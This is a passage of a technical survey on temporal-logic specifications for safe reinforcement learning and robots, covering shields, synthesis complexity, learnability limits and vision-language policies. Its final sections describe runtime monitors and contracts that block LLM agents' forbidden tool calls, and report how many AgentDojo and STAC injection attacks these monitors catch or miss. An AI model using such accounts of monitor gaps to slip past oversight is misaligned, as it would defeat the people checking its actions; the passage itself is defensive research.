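In one simulation, an agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it satisfied the formula in 99.56% of training episodes. In another, it had to reach two randomly moving targets within set periods, stay at each for ten steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It satisfied this formula in 95.2% of episodes. Most of the failures were late arrivals. These rates are high for a policy that is still learning, but they fall short of the stated aim of satisfying the formula in every episode. The simulated agent can move in any direction immediately. A car, which has to turn first, would need a more cautious barrier function.

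### Effects on learning

Shields reduce accidents during training. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents fell in only a few times.

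Shielded agents often learn faster too, since they waste fewer episodes on early crashes. In the water-tank task, Alshiekh and colleagues' agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In another of Pranger and Könighofer's environments, where an adversary patrols the grid, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary. A shield does not always improve performance on the task. When Alshiekh and colleagues gave a Seaquest agent a shield with simpler rules about surfacing, its score hardly changed.

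Safety constraints can also reduce reward. Yüksel and colleagues' agents earned less than an unconstrained agent because they had to keep leaving the high-reward area to recharge, which any policy satisfying the formula would have had to do. A loss caused by an overcautious model is easier to avoid. If the braking car's shield assumes a wet track, it never lets the car hold its speed near the wall, so the car never collects evidence that the track is dry. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling all actions in a simulator before shielded training starts.

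With a post-shield, the learner also needs a value for the action it proposed but did not take. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising that action or giving it the reward its replacement earned. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. Goodall and Belardinelli give blocked actions a value of zero, which works if no reward is negative. If every step had a negative reward, zero would make a blocked action look like the best choice.

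Crediting the proposed action with the replacement's reward can make the policy depend on the shield. Suppose the braking car always proposes to accelerate, and the shield brakes for it whenever necessary. The car collects good rewards and never crashes, so it learns that accelerating is right everywhere. Without the shield, a car following the same policy at speed 3 with seven free cells ahead hits the wall in two steps. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-shield must stay on after training, even if the agent received penalties, because penalties do not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

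A pre-shield also makes the agent dependent on the shield, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and so never learns how bad they are. A neural network may even give these actions high values by extrapolating from states where they were safe. A designer who wants to remove the shield eventually, for example because the real robot lacks the sensors the shield needs, has to test the policy in simulation with the shield switched off. The number of interventions late in training gives an early indication of this dependence for a post-shield, but not for a pre-shield, which prevents the agent from proposing unsafe actions at all.

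## Limits of computation and of learning from samples

The shield for the water tank came from a game with only 602 states. Larger problems run into three obstacles. A short formula may need an enormous automaton, a robot with many moving parts may have more states than a computer can store, and a learning agent may never see the rare event its success depends on. Faster computers help somewhat with large automata and large numbers of states, but they cannot add a rare event that is missing from the data.

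### Short formulas with enormous automata

Suppose a robot drives past a row of doors, each of which broadcasts a code of $n$ binary digits. At the end of the run a supervisor sends one code, and the robot must have passed a door with that code. An LTL formula can express this requirement by comparing codes digit by digit, so its length grows only as about $n^2$. A deterministic automaton needs a different state for each set of codes the robot could have heard, because the supervisor might send any code. There are $2^n$ codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ such sets, which is 256 for three digits and more than four billion for five.

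Every translation from LTL to deterministic automata produces this doubly exponential growth for some formulas. A nondeterministic automaton needs only about $2^n$ states here, because it can guess which door will matter and remember only that door's code. A controller can't rely on such guesses.

Designing a controller that satisfies an LTL formula whatever its surroundings do is just as hard. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Several useful kinds of formula escape:

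- "Never enter a bad state" and "reach a good state" need automata with two states, and the time to solve the game grows in proportion to the size of its graph.
- If a formula refers only to the past, the automaton just has to store whether each part of the formula currently holds. With $m$ parts it needs at most $2^m$ states, which is one exponential instead of two.
- Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a fragment called GR(1) takes time cubic in the number of states of the game. Its formulas say that if the surroundings keep doing certain things, the robot must keep doing others. An example is $GF\,\textit{corridor clear}\rightarrow GF\,\textit{dock}$. Rules about what may happen from one step to the next are also allowed.

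Ordinary requirements are rarely close to the worst case. The monitors for the 97 common LTL formulas discussed earlier had at most eight states. For most robots, the number of physical states is a bigger problem than the formula.

### More states than a computer can store

A robot arm with five joints has ten state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. If a designer divides each variable into 20 bins, the grid has $20^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{13}$. Storing one bit per cell takes 1.3 terabytes. At a million cells per second, one pass of the backward calculation that produces a shield takes about four months, and the calculation may need many passes. The grid is also coarse, with bins 18 degrees wide for a joint that can turn all the way round. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

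Dividing the state space into larger cells reduces the computation but makes the shield stricter, because each action has more possible outcomes and the shield blocks more actions. If the cells are too large, the calculation may classify no state as safe. Shields and verified controllers face this problem because they need an answer for every state the robot might reach. Monitors avoid it because they follow one run at a time, and neural-network policies avoid it because they never list the states.

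A better choice of coordinates can make a coarse grid sufficient. For example, a robot circling a point crosses square cells at every angle, but in polar coordinates centred on that point it stays in one row of cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) shows that in extreme cases a simple grid works in the new coordinates when no grid works in the original ones, and that the shield's guarantee still holds. However, the implementation checks cells by the inexact sampling described earlier.

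Another approach splits the environment into parts and builds a shield for each. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that don't know exactly where they are. Such an agent must track the set of places where it could be, and a grid of 36 cells has almost 69 billion such sets, although few may occur in practice. The agent may take only the actions that every relevant shield permits. In one small example, a single shield has 37 states and takes one second to compute, while the partial shields have 26 states and take two seconds in total. Splitting saved little at this size, so any benefit would have to come from larger environments.

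State counts from different methods are hard to compare, since one method may store a whole grid and another only the states it has reached. The largest structure in recent work on planning is much bigger than these shields. Pries, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization*, planned a drone's route through an underground cave. The drone had to find three casualties, two of whom had phones it had to contact first, and return to base. They divided the cave into 324 boxes and the trajectory into 212 segments, and the formula's automaton had 409 states, giving about 28 million combinations. Their method found a route in 257 seconds. That was one route from one starting point, whereas a shield for the same cave would have to cover every position and speed from which the drone might need help.

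### Planning with yes-or-no variables

Because a planner needs only one good trajectory, it can search for it directly without covering the whole state space. The standard exact method for STL is *mixed-integer programming*, in which some unknowns, such as positions, can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 variables represent the choices that "or", "eventually" and "until" leave open. For each predicate at each time step, the planner adds a condition such as

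$$r\le\mu(x_t)+M(1-z),$$

where $r$ is the robustness the planner tries to raise, $z$ is a switch and $M$ is a very large number. If $z=1$, the predicate's margin limits the robustness. If $z=0$, the large number makes the condition irrelevant. "And" turns on the switches of all its parts, while "eventually" has to turn on at least one.

If the robot's motion is linear and each predicate describes a convex region, the solver finds the trajectory with the highest robustness or proves that the task is impossible. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, and the usual encoding needs one for every predicate at every step. In 2015, *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* concluded that real-time use was restricted to small systems.

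Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduced the number of 0-or-1 variables by writing each choice as a binary number. Six binary digits are enough to choose one of 50 moments for an "eventually", and "always" needs none because it leaves nothing to choose. For "always $a$ and eventually $b$" over 50 steps, the number of variables falls from 100 to 6. They tested the method on four tasks for a simple robot moving in a plane, and the table shows the solving times in seconds.

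| Task | 25 steps, usual | 25 steps, fewer variables | 50 steps, usual | 50 steps, fewer variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 749 | 13 |
| Narrow passages | 2.3 | 5.9 | 169 | 158 |
| One target from each of five groups | 3.4 | 16.8 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Collect keys to open doors | 8.5 | 8.8 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

The new encoding is faster on every 50-step task, and much faster on three of them. On the shorter tasks it is often slower, perhaps because commercial solvers can use the extra variables to simplify a problem before solving it. Solving time still grows steeply with the horizon for both encodings. Doubling the horizon of the key task made even the better encoding about 160 times slower. Kurtz and Lin point out that planning for STL is NP-hard, so any method that always finds a solution when one exists must take exponential time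 on some problems, unless P = NP.

Planning is harder still for robots with nonlinear motion, such as cars. In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) planned for vehicles that had to register at one of three charging stations, reach a goal within 12 steps and avoid one another. They gave a mixed-integer solver up to 10,000 seconds to find any satisfying plan and ran it ten times for each number of vehicles. Their own method settles the choices one set at a time.

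| Vehicles | Mixed-integer runs that succeeded | Average time of those runs | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 132 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 563 s | 13 s |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 s | 65 s |
| 6 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 s | 42 s |
| 7 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 s | 76 s |
| 8 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 s | 135 s |

The method lists sets of predicates and times, each of which is enough to satisfy the formula. For "at A at some step from 0 to 2, and also at some step from 1 to 3", three sets cover every possibility: A at step 1, A at step 2, or A at both 0 and 3. The planner then makes a rough plan using smoothed robustness and ranks the sets by how nearly that plan satisfies them. It takes the best-ranked set, solves an ordinary optimization problem with those predicates and times fixed, and moves to the next set if that fails.

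With eight vehicles there are about $3\times10^{26}$ combinations of times, stations and goals, too many to try them all, so the planner depends on ranking them well. In five of ten variations of the eight-vehicle problem, the top-ranked combination was impossible, but the planner never had to try more than six. The implementation also skips choices that the geometry rules out, such as a station inside a forbidden zone, which a general-purpose solver would have to eliminate itself. In a harder problem, the first workable combination could be a billion places down the ranking.

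### What faster planners give up

Gradient methods avoid 0-or-1 variables by following the slope of robustness, but they can get stuck on the wrong choice. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. A robot can stop anywhere from −1 to 1 and must stop at one of two docks. One dock covers positions 1.5 to 2.5, which the robot can't reach, and the other covers −1.5 to −0.5, which it can partly reach. From position 0.7 the unreachable dock is closer, so a small step towards it raises the robustness. The optimizer therefore moves to 1 and stops there, although any position from −1 to −0.5 would satisfy the formula.

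Sampling methods try many action sequences and keep or combine the best ones. On long tasks, a random sequence has only a tiny chance of satisfying the whole formula. Zheng and colleagues compared all these kinds of planners with *STL-SVPIO*, their population method described earlier. On a simple task with one obstacle and one goal, *STL-SVPIO* took 19 milliseconds and reached a robustness of 0.11. The mixed-integer solver took 325 milliseconds and reached 0.50, while the gradient method *STLCG++* took 927 milliseconds and failed.

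The ranking changed on four harder tasks, three of which required several robots to coordinate. The mixed-integer solver had ten hours for each and succeeded on two. It ran out of time on a 600-step route through a field of obstacles. On a task where robots had to queue for a narrow corridor, it found a plan that satisfied its linear approximation of the distances but violated the real formula. *STLCG++* failed on the same two tasks. Zheng and colleagues searched 100 to 400 settings for each method, and only *STL-SVPIO* succeeded on all four tasks. It isn't always fast, though, and took over ten minutes to plan for a robot arm with seven joints.

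The cave planner of Pries and colleagues uses continuous optimization to smooth the trajectory without regard to obstacles or rules, then searches its graph for the valid sequence of boxes and automaton states closest to that trajectory. Repeated corrections bring the two closer together. On five benchmark tasks it took between 0.7 and 7.5 seconds, while an exact planner for equally smooth trajectories found no solution within 20 minutes on four of them. A simpler exact planner solved three tasks and tolerated larger delays, 19.3 time units against 13.2 on one of them. Pries and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to converge in general, and on one benchmark it settled on a route with an unnecessary loop.

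An older shortcut is to let the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, solve the easier problem and round the result. Tumova and colleagues note that this works well when the choices form a path through a graph of convex regions, because the fractional solution is then usually close to a real path.

All of these methods can still certify a plan they find by computing its exact robustness, but their failures are ambiguous. An exact solver that finishes without a solution shows that none exists within its model, whereas a gradient or sampling method may fail because the task is impossible or because the search started in the wrong place. The ranked method of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues falls between the two, since it is sure to find an existing solution only if its optimizer solves every solvable problem it is given, which optimizers for nonlinear motion can't guarantee.

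### One rare event and two possible worlds

Everything so far assumes that the planner knows how the robot and its surroundings behave. A reinforcement learner has to find this out by trying actions, so even unlimited computing power may not be enough.

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee lets a designer choose an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ and know in advance how many samples the learner needs. With that many samples, the learner has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of returning a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved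 that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. No algorithm can give the guarantee for "eventually reach the dock" or "never touch the box", because neither has a time limit.

The proof uses two environments that look almost identical. For example, a robot might be in a room with two buttons and have to reach a dock eventually. In one environment, each press of the left button has a small probability $p$ of opening a passage to the dock, and each press of the right button has the same probability of dropping the robot into an inescapable pit. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. In either one, the robot can reach the dock with certainty by pressing the correct button until the passage opens.

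Let $p$ be 1 in 1,000. A learner that presses buttons 1,000 times sees neither the passage nor the pit with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. It then has no information about which world it is in. Whatever rule it uses to choose, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, so its overall chance of failure there is at least 18%. In general, after $N$ presses this chance is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep it below $\delta$, the learner needs

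$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, that is 1,609 presses when $p=1/1000$ and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Whatever number the designer fixes in advance will be too small if $p$ is small enough. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without travelling there.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the robot must reach the dock within 100 steps. With $p=1/1000$, even the correct button succeeds in only $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, of runs, so choosing the wrong one reduces the satisfaction probability by at most 0.095. If $p$ is much smaller, the choice hardly matters, and if it is much larger, the learner will soon find out what the buttons do. Without a deadline, choosing the wrong button reduces the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, however small $p$ is.

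Yang and colleagues extend the construction to every formula without a fixed horizon by arranging the states so that, as before, satisfying the formula depends on which passage opens. They also ran several published algorithms and measured how often each produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. Every algorithm needed more samples as the critical transition became rarer.

### Small errors in the model

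Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, and showed that even a nearly perfect model can lead to the worst possible policy. Their example, adapted from earlier work, amounts to a robot that stands on a ledge and must never fall off. In reality, it can stand still safely forever, but it always falls if it jumps to another ledge. Suppose the probabilities in its learned model are wrong by one in a million, so that in the model the robot has that chance of slipping at every step it stands still, and the same chance of landing safely if it jumps.

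In the model, a robot that keeps standing still over an infinite run will eventually slip, so its probability of staying safe is zero, while a jump has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching permanent safety. The best policy in the model is therefore to jump at once, but in reality the jump always fails. Over 100 steps the problem disappears, because even in the model standing still is safe with probability 0.9999.

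Discounted rewards do not have this sensitivity, because events in the distant future count for almost nothing, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them. Alur and colleagues show that safety formulas cannot inherit this guarantee through a conversion to discounted rewards that takes one environment step at a time. A policy that is nearly optimal for such a reward may be far from optimal for the formula. The conversions described earlier do find the right policy when a parameter such as $\zeta$ or the discount is close enough to 1. How close depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a designer can choose a large value but cannot be sure it is large enough.

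These are worst-case results, so a learner may still succeed in an ordinary room, where the events that matter may happen often enough to learn from. But the results mean that the designer can't tell from the number of samples alone whether it will.

### What it costs to restore a guarantee

Giving the algorithm more information about the environment can restore the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) does this with a number $T$ called the *recurrence time*. Under any policy that picks its action from the current state alone, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state in such a group twice within $T$ steps, which is enough to show what it will do forever.

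Their algorithm treats every action it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success, which gives the policy a reason to try it. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach such an action within $T$ steps. The number of samples then grows polynomially with $T$ and the other quantities. But in the two-button room with $p=1/1000$, it takes about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance that something happens. To supply $T$, the designer must know roughly how rare the rare events are, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that this information is missing.

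The guarantee requires many samples even in a tiny environment. Perez and colleagues tested a grid world in which the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. Paired with the automaton, it had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, their formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a state before the algorithm treats its estimate as accurate. The run took 40 minutes. The theorem then guarantees a satisfaction probability within $6\varepsilon$, or 0.3, of the best, with 90% confidence. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the theory requires far more data than the task needs.

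If the designer knows the smallest transition probability but not $T$, another formula gives an upper limit on $T$. In this grid that probability is 0.2, and the limit is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Using this limit would make the required number of samples impractically large.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee by returning a policy together with whatever error bound the data support. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound may be 1, which allows the policy to be as bad as possible.

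Discounted versions of temporal logic change the objective instead, giving less weight to later events so that a finite amount of data can determine nearly all of a formula's value. But this means a late violation hardly matters. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 1,000 has about 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one. That may suit a task where early success is worth more, but a safety rule such as "never touch a person" is just as important late in a run as at the start.

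Every bounded STL formula has a finite horizon, so by the theorem it is learnable if time moves in discrete steps and the environment has finitely many states. Designers often want deadlines anyway, so bounded STL is the most natural response to the theorem for robots. However, the number of samples needed still grows with the number of states. For the five-jointed arm with $10^{13}$ cells, even a number of samples proportional to the number of cells would be too many to collect. A neural network that learns from less data does so by generalizing, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

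The other drawback is that the guarantee ends with the horizon. A designer who wants a delivery robot never to come too close to anyone has to specify a fixed period instead, such as an hour. Even a policy that violates the rule in only 0.1% of one-hour shifts has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 shifts, if the shifts are independent.

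## Specifications for vision-language robots and language-model agents

Most policies in the experiments so far were small networks, each trained for one task, that received positions and speeds as numbers. Large pretrained models instead take images and ordinary language, and a single model handles many tasks. Retraining such a model for every new rule would be expensive, and none of its inputs is a signal such as "distance to the nearest person". To make the model follow a formula, a designer needs a way for the formula to influence the model and a way to compute the formula's predicates from what the model observes.

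### A formula as an input to the policy

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs the robot's next movements. The instruction usually leaves out limits such as how much clearance to keep. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an STL formula as a third input, so one policy can follow different rules without retraining.

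They started from an existing VLA and trained it to fly a simulated quadcopter through warehouses, visiting target regions in a given order. A second network converts the formula's syntax tree into a short sequence of vectors, which the VLA receives along with the images and the instruction. They first trained this network to predict the robustness of recorded flights, which it can only do well if its vectors capture the formula's thresholds and time windows.

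The policy learned from recorded flights, which a monitor had scored against a large set of generated formulas. In the first stage, the policy imitated flights that satisfied the formula it was given. The second stage used 13,494 pairs of flights. Both flights in a pair had the same task, warehouse and formula and similar starting points, but one satisfied the formula and the other violated it. Training pushed the policy towards the satisfying flight and away from the violating one. An extra penalty applied if the policy got worse at reproducing the satisfying flight, since it could otherwise have widened the gap between the two by getting worse at reproducing both.

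| Method | Formulas seen in training: satisfied | Task done | Formulas with new structures: satisfied | Task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without the formula | 41.3% | 90.5% | 56.8% | 89.3% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| Imitation plus smoothed robustness | 76.2% | 68.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| The same, with robustness weighted double | 78.8% | 45.0% | 81.8% | 42.0% |
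| Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

The policy that was not given the formula satisfied about half of the formulas by accident, so many were easy to satisfy. Logic-VLA still violated the formula in 18% of the runs in each column, and in 25% when the formula had a familiar structure but new thresholds and time windows. The table gives satisfaction and task success separately, but for the formulas seen in training, the two rates imply that at least 71% of Logic-VLA's runs achieved both.

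The double-weighted version shows, in a trained model, a problem that earlier sections illustrated mostly with constructed examples. On the formulas seen in training, its average robustness was 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, yet it satisfied them slightly less often. Its worst run scored −5.79, compared with −1.62 for Logic-VLA. It gained clearance that the formulas did not require, but its task success fell to about half that of Logic-VLA.

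Simply adding the formula's text to the instruction worked less well, giving 66.5% satisfaction on the formulas seen in training after the same two training stages.

All the formulas compared the drone's own coordinates with fixed values, so none of them depended on finding a person or an object in the image. The drone also flew for four seconds between camera observations, which would be a long time near people. Because the formula is only an input, it does not guarantee that the network will follow it. A robot that must not break the rule still needs a shield or a fallback outside the policy.

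Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of Logic-VLA in *GraF-VTA*, using a simulated car and formulas that referred to objects in the image. The adapted version satisfied 2 of 128 formulas with one attempt each, and 35 with the best of 1,024 attempts. Their own method satisfied 22 and 82. These results may understate Logic-VLA's performance, because the original was built for a different robot. The counts of 35 and 82 include any formula satisfied by at least one of the 1,024 attempts. Liu and colleagues identified the satisfying attempt afterwards by computing its exact robustness, which a robot relying on cameras could not do.

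### A formula that a controller executes

In STeP, Torshizi and colleagues keep the formula outside the policy. A general vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and writes one STL formula for the whole task. A program splits the formula into subtasks, such as opening a drawer and then picking up a cup, and adds every permanent safety rule to each one. A conventional planner finds a path for each subtask. A controller then chooses movements ten times a second that follow the path and raise the formula's smoothed robustness over the next 1.6 seconds.

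STeP was tested on 49 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with an added rule about space, order or time. One baseline was SmolVLA, a small VLA. The other kept STeP's planner and controller, but the vision-language model wrote a cost function for the controller instead of an STL formula.

| System | Task done | Some rule broken | Task done and no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
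| Cost function instead of STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

On the tasks with timing rules alone, STeP achieved 73% and both baselines 0%. (Torshizi and colleagues also give SmolVLA's violation rate as 66%, but its results by category average to 53%.)

Most of STeP's timing ability comes from the plan. A deadline ten seconds away has little effect on a controller that looks 1.6 seconds ahead, so the arm can wait when it is early but has trouble catching up when it is late. The smoothing can also hide small violations, because STeP replaces the minimum with a weighted average that is never below it. With STeP's sharpness setting of 30, if the arm is one centimetre too close at one of 16 steps and has five centimetres to spare at the other 15, the smoothed score is about +3 centimetres.

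The robustness record helps the system recover after a failure. In one test, the robot had to close a drawer that a ketchup bottle was blocking. The record showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still partly open. With a history containing this record, images and the robot's state, the system removed the bottle and closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 without the history. Because the history included more than the robustness record, the difference is not due to robustness alone.

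### From pixels to predicates

In simulation, STeP had an advantage unrelated to logic because it read the exact position of every object from the simulator, while SmolVLA had to work from images. This advantage cannot explain the whole difference, because the cost-function version used the same positions and did only slightly better than SmolVLA. On a real arm, where STeP had to use cameras, a vision model labelled the objects and a depth camera estimated the centre of each. STeP still beat the cost-function version in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

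Estimating an object's centre is enough for many pick-and-place tasks but can make a distance predicate inaccurate. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from a box that is 30 centimetres wide. A gripper touching the side of the box is 15 centimetres from its centre, so a predicate that uses the distance to the centre gives a margin of +5 centimetres.

Robustness is a tolerance on the predicate values, so a designer who knows that distances are accurate to five centimetres can trust any verdict with a margin above five centimetres. Camera errors rarely have such a limit. They are usually small but occasionally large, and a longer run is more likely to include a large error that could make the verdict wrong.

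Suppose a robot keeps a true margin of ten centimetres from a person for 100 frames, and each measured distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five centimetres. One frame has a 2.3% chance of showing a violation. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

$$1-0.977^{100}\approx0.90,$$

so the monitor will probably report a violation that did not happen. "Eventually" has the opposite bias. A robot that waits ten centimetres outside its goal region for 100 frames has the same 90% chance of appearing to enter it. Errors in consecutive frames usually resemble each other, which reduces both effects, and requiring a predicate to hold for several frames reduces them further. But longer runs and stricter minima make robustness more sensitive to the worst measurement, which is often the least reliable one.

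The vision model can also mistake one object for another, which causes a different kind of error. If it confuses two cups, the monitor computes an exact margin for the wrong cup. Liu and colleagues tested whether their network connects the names in a formula to the right objects. They kept the image fixed, swapped two object labels in the formula and measured the change in the network's attention, which is how heavily it weights each part of the image. In the simplest of five environments, attention shifted clearly towards the newly named object. The average shift was close to zero for a robot arm and for an ant-shaped robot in a maze. Attention is only indirect evidence, though, and the arm satisfied 68% of its formulas when Liu and colleagues counted the best of 1,024 attempts.

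Some predicates have no physical margin. For "the cup is clean", a classifier might return a probability of 0.9, and subtracting a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.4. That number has the form of a robustness value, but it measures the classifier's confidence, not how much dirt would change the verdict.

### Rules over tool calls

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as a request to look up an order, and other software runs the function and returns the result. The agent's trajectory is the log of these calls and results. Reading a predicate such as "the agent issued a refund" from this log requires no camera. The rule "no payment before identity is checked" becomes

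$$(\neg\textit{pay}\;U\;\textit{checked})\;\vee\;G\neg\textit{pay},$$

where the second part covers sessions without any payment.

This formula has a gap. An agent that checks Anna's identity and then pays from Ben's account satisfies it. The rule needs a variable for the customer:

$$\forall c,t:\ \textit{pay}(c,t)\rightarrow\exists t'<t:\ \textit{checked}(c,t').$$

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforce such rules with a system called Agent-C. The designer writes rules with words such as "before" and "after", and the system translates them into first-order logic, which has the variables that LTL lacks. It then checks each call before any tool runs it:

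1. The language model proposes a function and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the log, together with relevant facts such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, looks for any continuation of the log that would satisfy the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C erases it and the model generates another.

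A payment from Anna's account without an earlier check fails at step 3, because a later check would come too late. An agent that must close every file it opens can still open one, because it can close the file later. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the function name and lower the probability of the rejected choice. The necessary probabilities are not available from commercial models, so Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After too many failures, it records an error instead of a call.

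The tests used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept the rules.

| Model and setting | Rules kept: alone | Rules kept: Agent-C | Tasks completed: alone | Tasks completed: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
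| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, since no call goes ahead without the solver's approval. Task completion is more informative, because a system that blocked everything would also follow most rules. Task completion rose in every row, although checking made Qwen3-32B's runs 44% longer on average.

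"After" rules are harder to enforce. An agent can stop with a file still open, and all Agent-C can do is end the run with an error status. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues covers only runs that end without an error status. The rules also depend on what enters the log. For actions that need the user's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records consent, so an agent that used it without asking the user would apparently satisfy the rule. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) warns that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

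### Contracts for agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which is based on software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work. Each *contract* has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, if the policy service supplies a valid refund limit, the agent must stay within it. When something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract.

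ContrAgent writes both parts in a version of LTL for finite runs. It evaluates the predicates from the proposed call and from counters kept outside the formula, then rewrites the formula into what remains to be satisfied. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. After approval, only the limit remains. If the agent then proposes a 50-dollar refund, the remaining formula becomes false and ContrAgent blocks the call. It sends the reason back to the model, which can propose something else.

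Agent-C and ContrAgent are shields, but neither needs to compute a winning region like the one for the braking car. A car has to start braking before the danger point, whereas an agent can usually just not make the call. Refusing a call is therefore enough to enforce most "not before" rules, but not obligations. If the agent must send a confirmation after issuing a refund, ContrAgent can remind the agent at the end of the session, and it records a violation if the agent still doesn't comply.

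Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on tasks in seven customer-service fields, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. The agent alone completed 91% of allowed tasks and refrained from 32% of forbidden ones. Putting the rules in its prompt changed these figures to 64% and 94%, and having a second language model judge each call changed them to 24% and 98%. ContrAgent achieved 90% and 98%, and added about a tenth as much time as the second model. With a weaker agent, the prompted rules prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. Success on allowed tasks with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a shield can't make the agent more capable.

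They also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outside text tries to redirect an agent. The contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% made no harmful tool call, so the contracts had nothing to block. The contracts' lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have.

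### What the logs record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well general rules work without such tailoring. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. They ran an existing monitor over recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of attacks that combine tool calls that each look harmless. No agent ran during the study, so it measured whether the rules would have raised an alarm, not how an agent would have reacted.

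The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call.

The false alarms arose mainly because the logs lacked approvals. AgentDojo lets the user send only one message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything later and the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues found that 52.5% of runs in a benchmark with real conversations contained an approval before the relevant action, so agent logs do not inherently lack this information.

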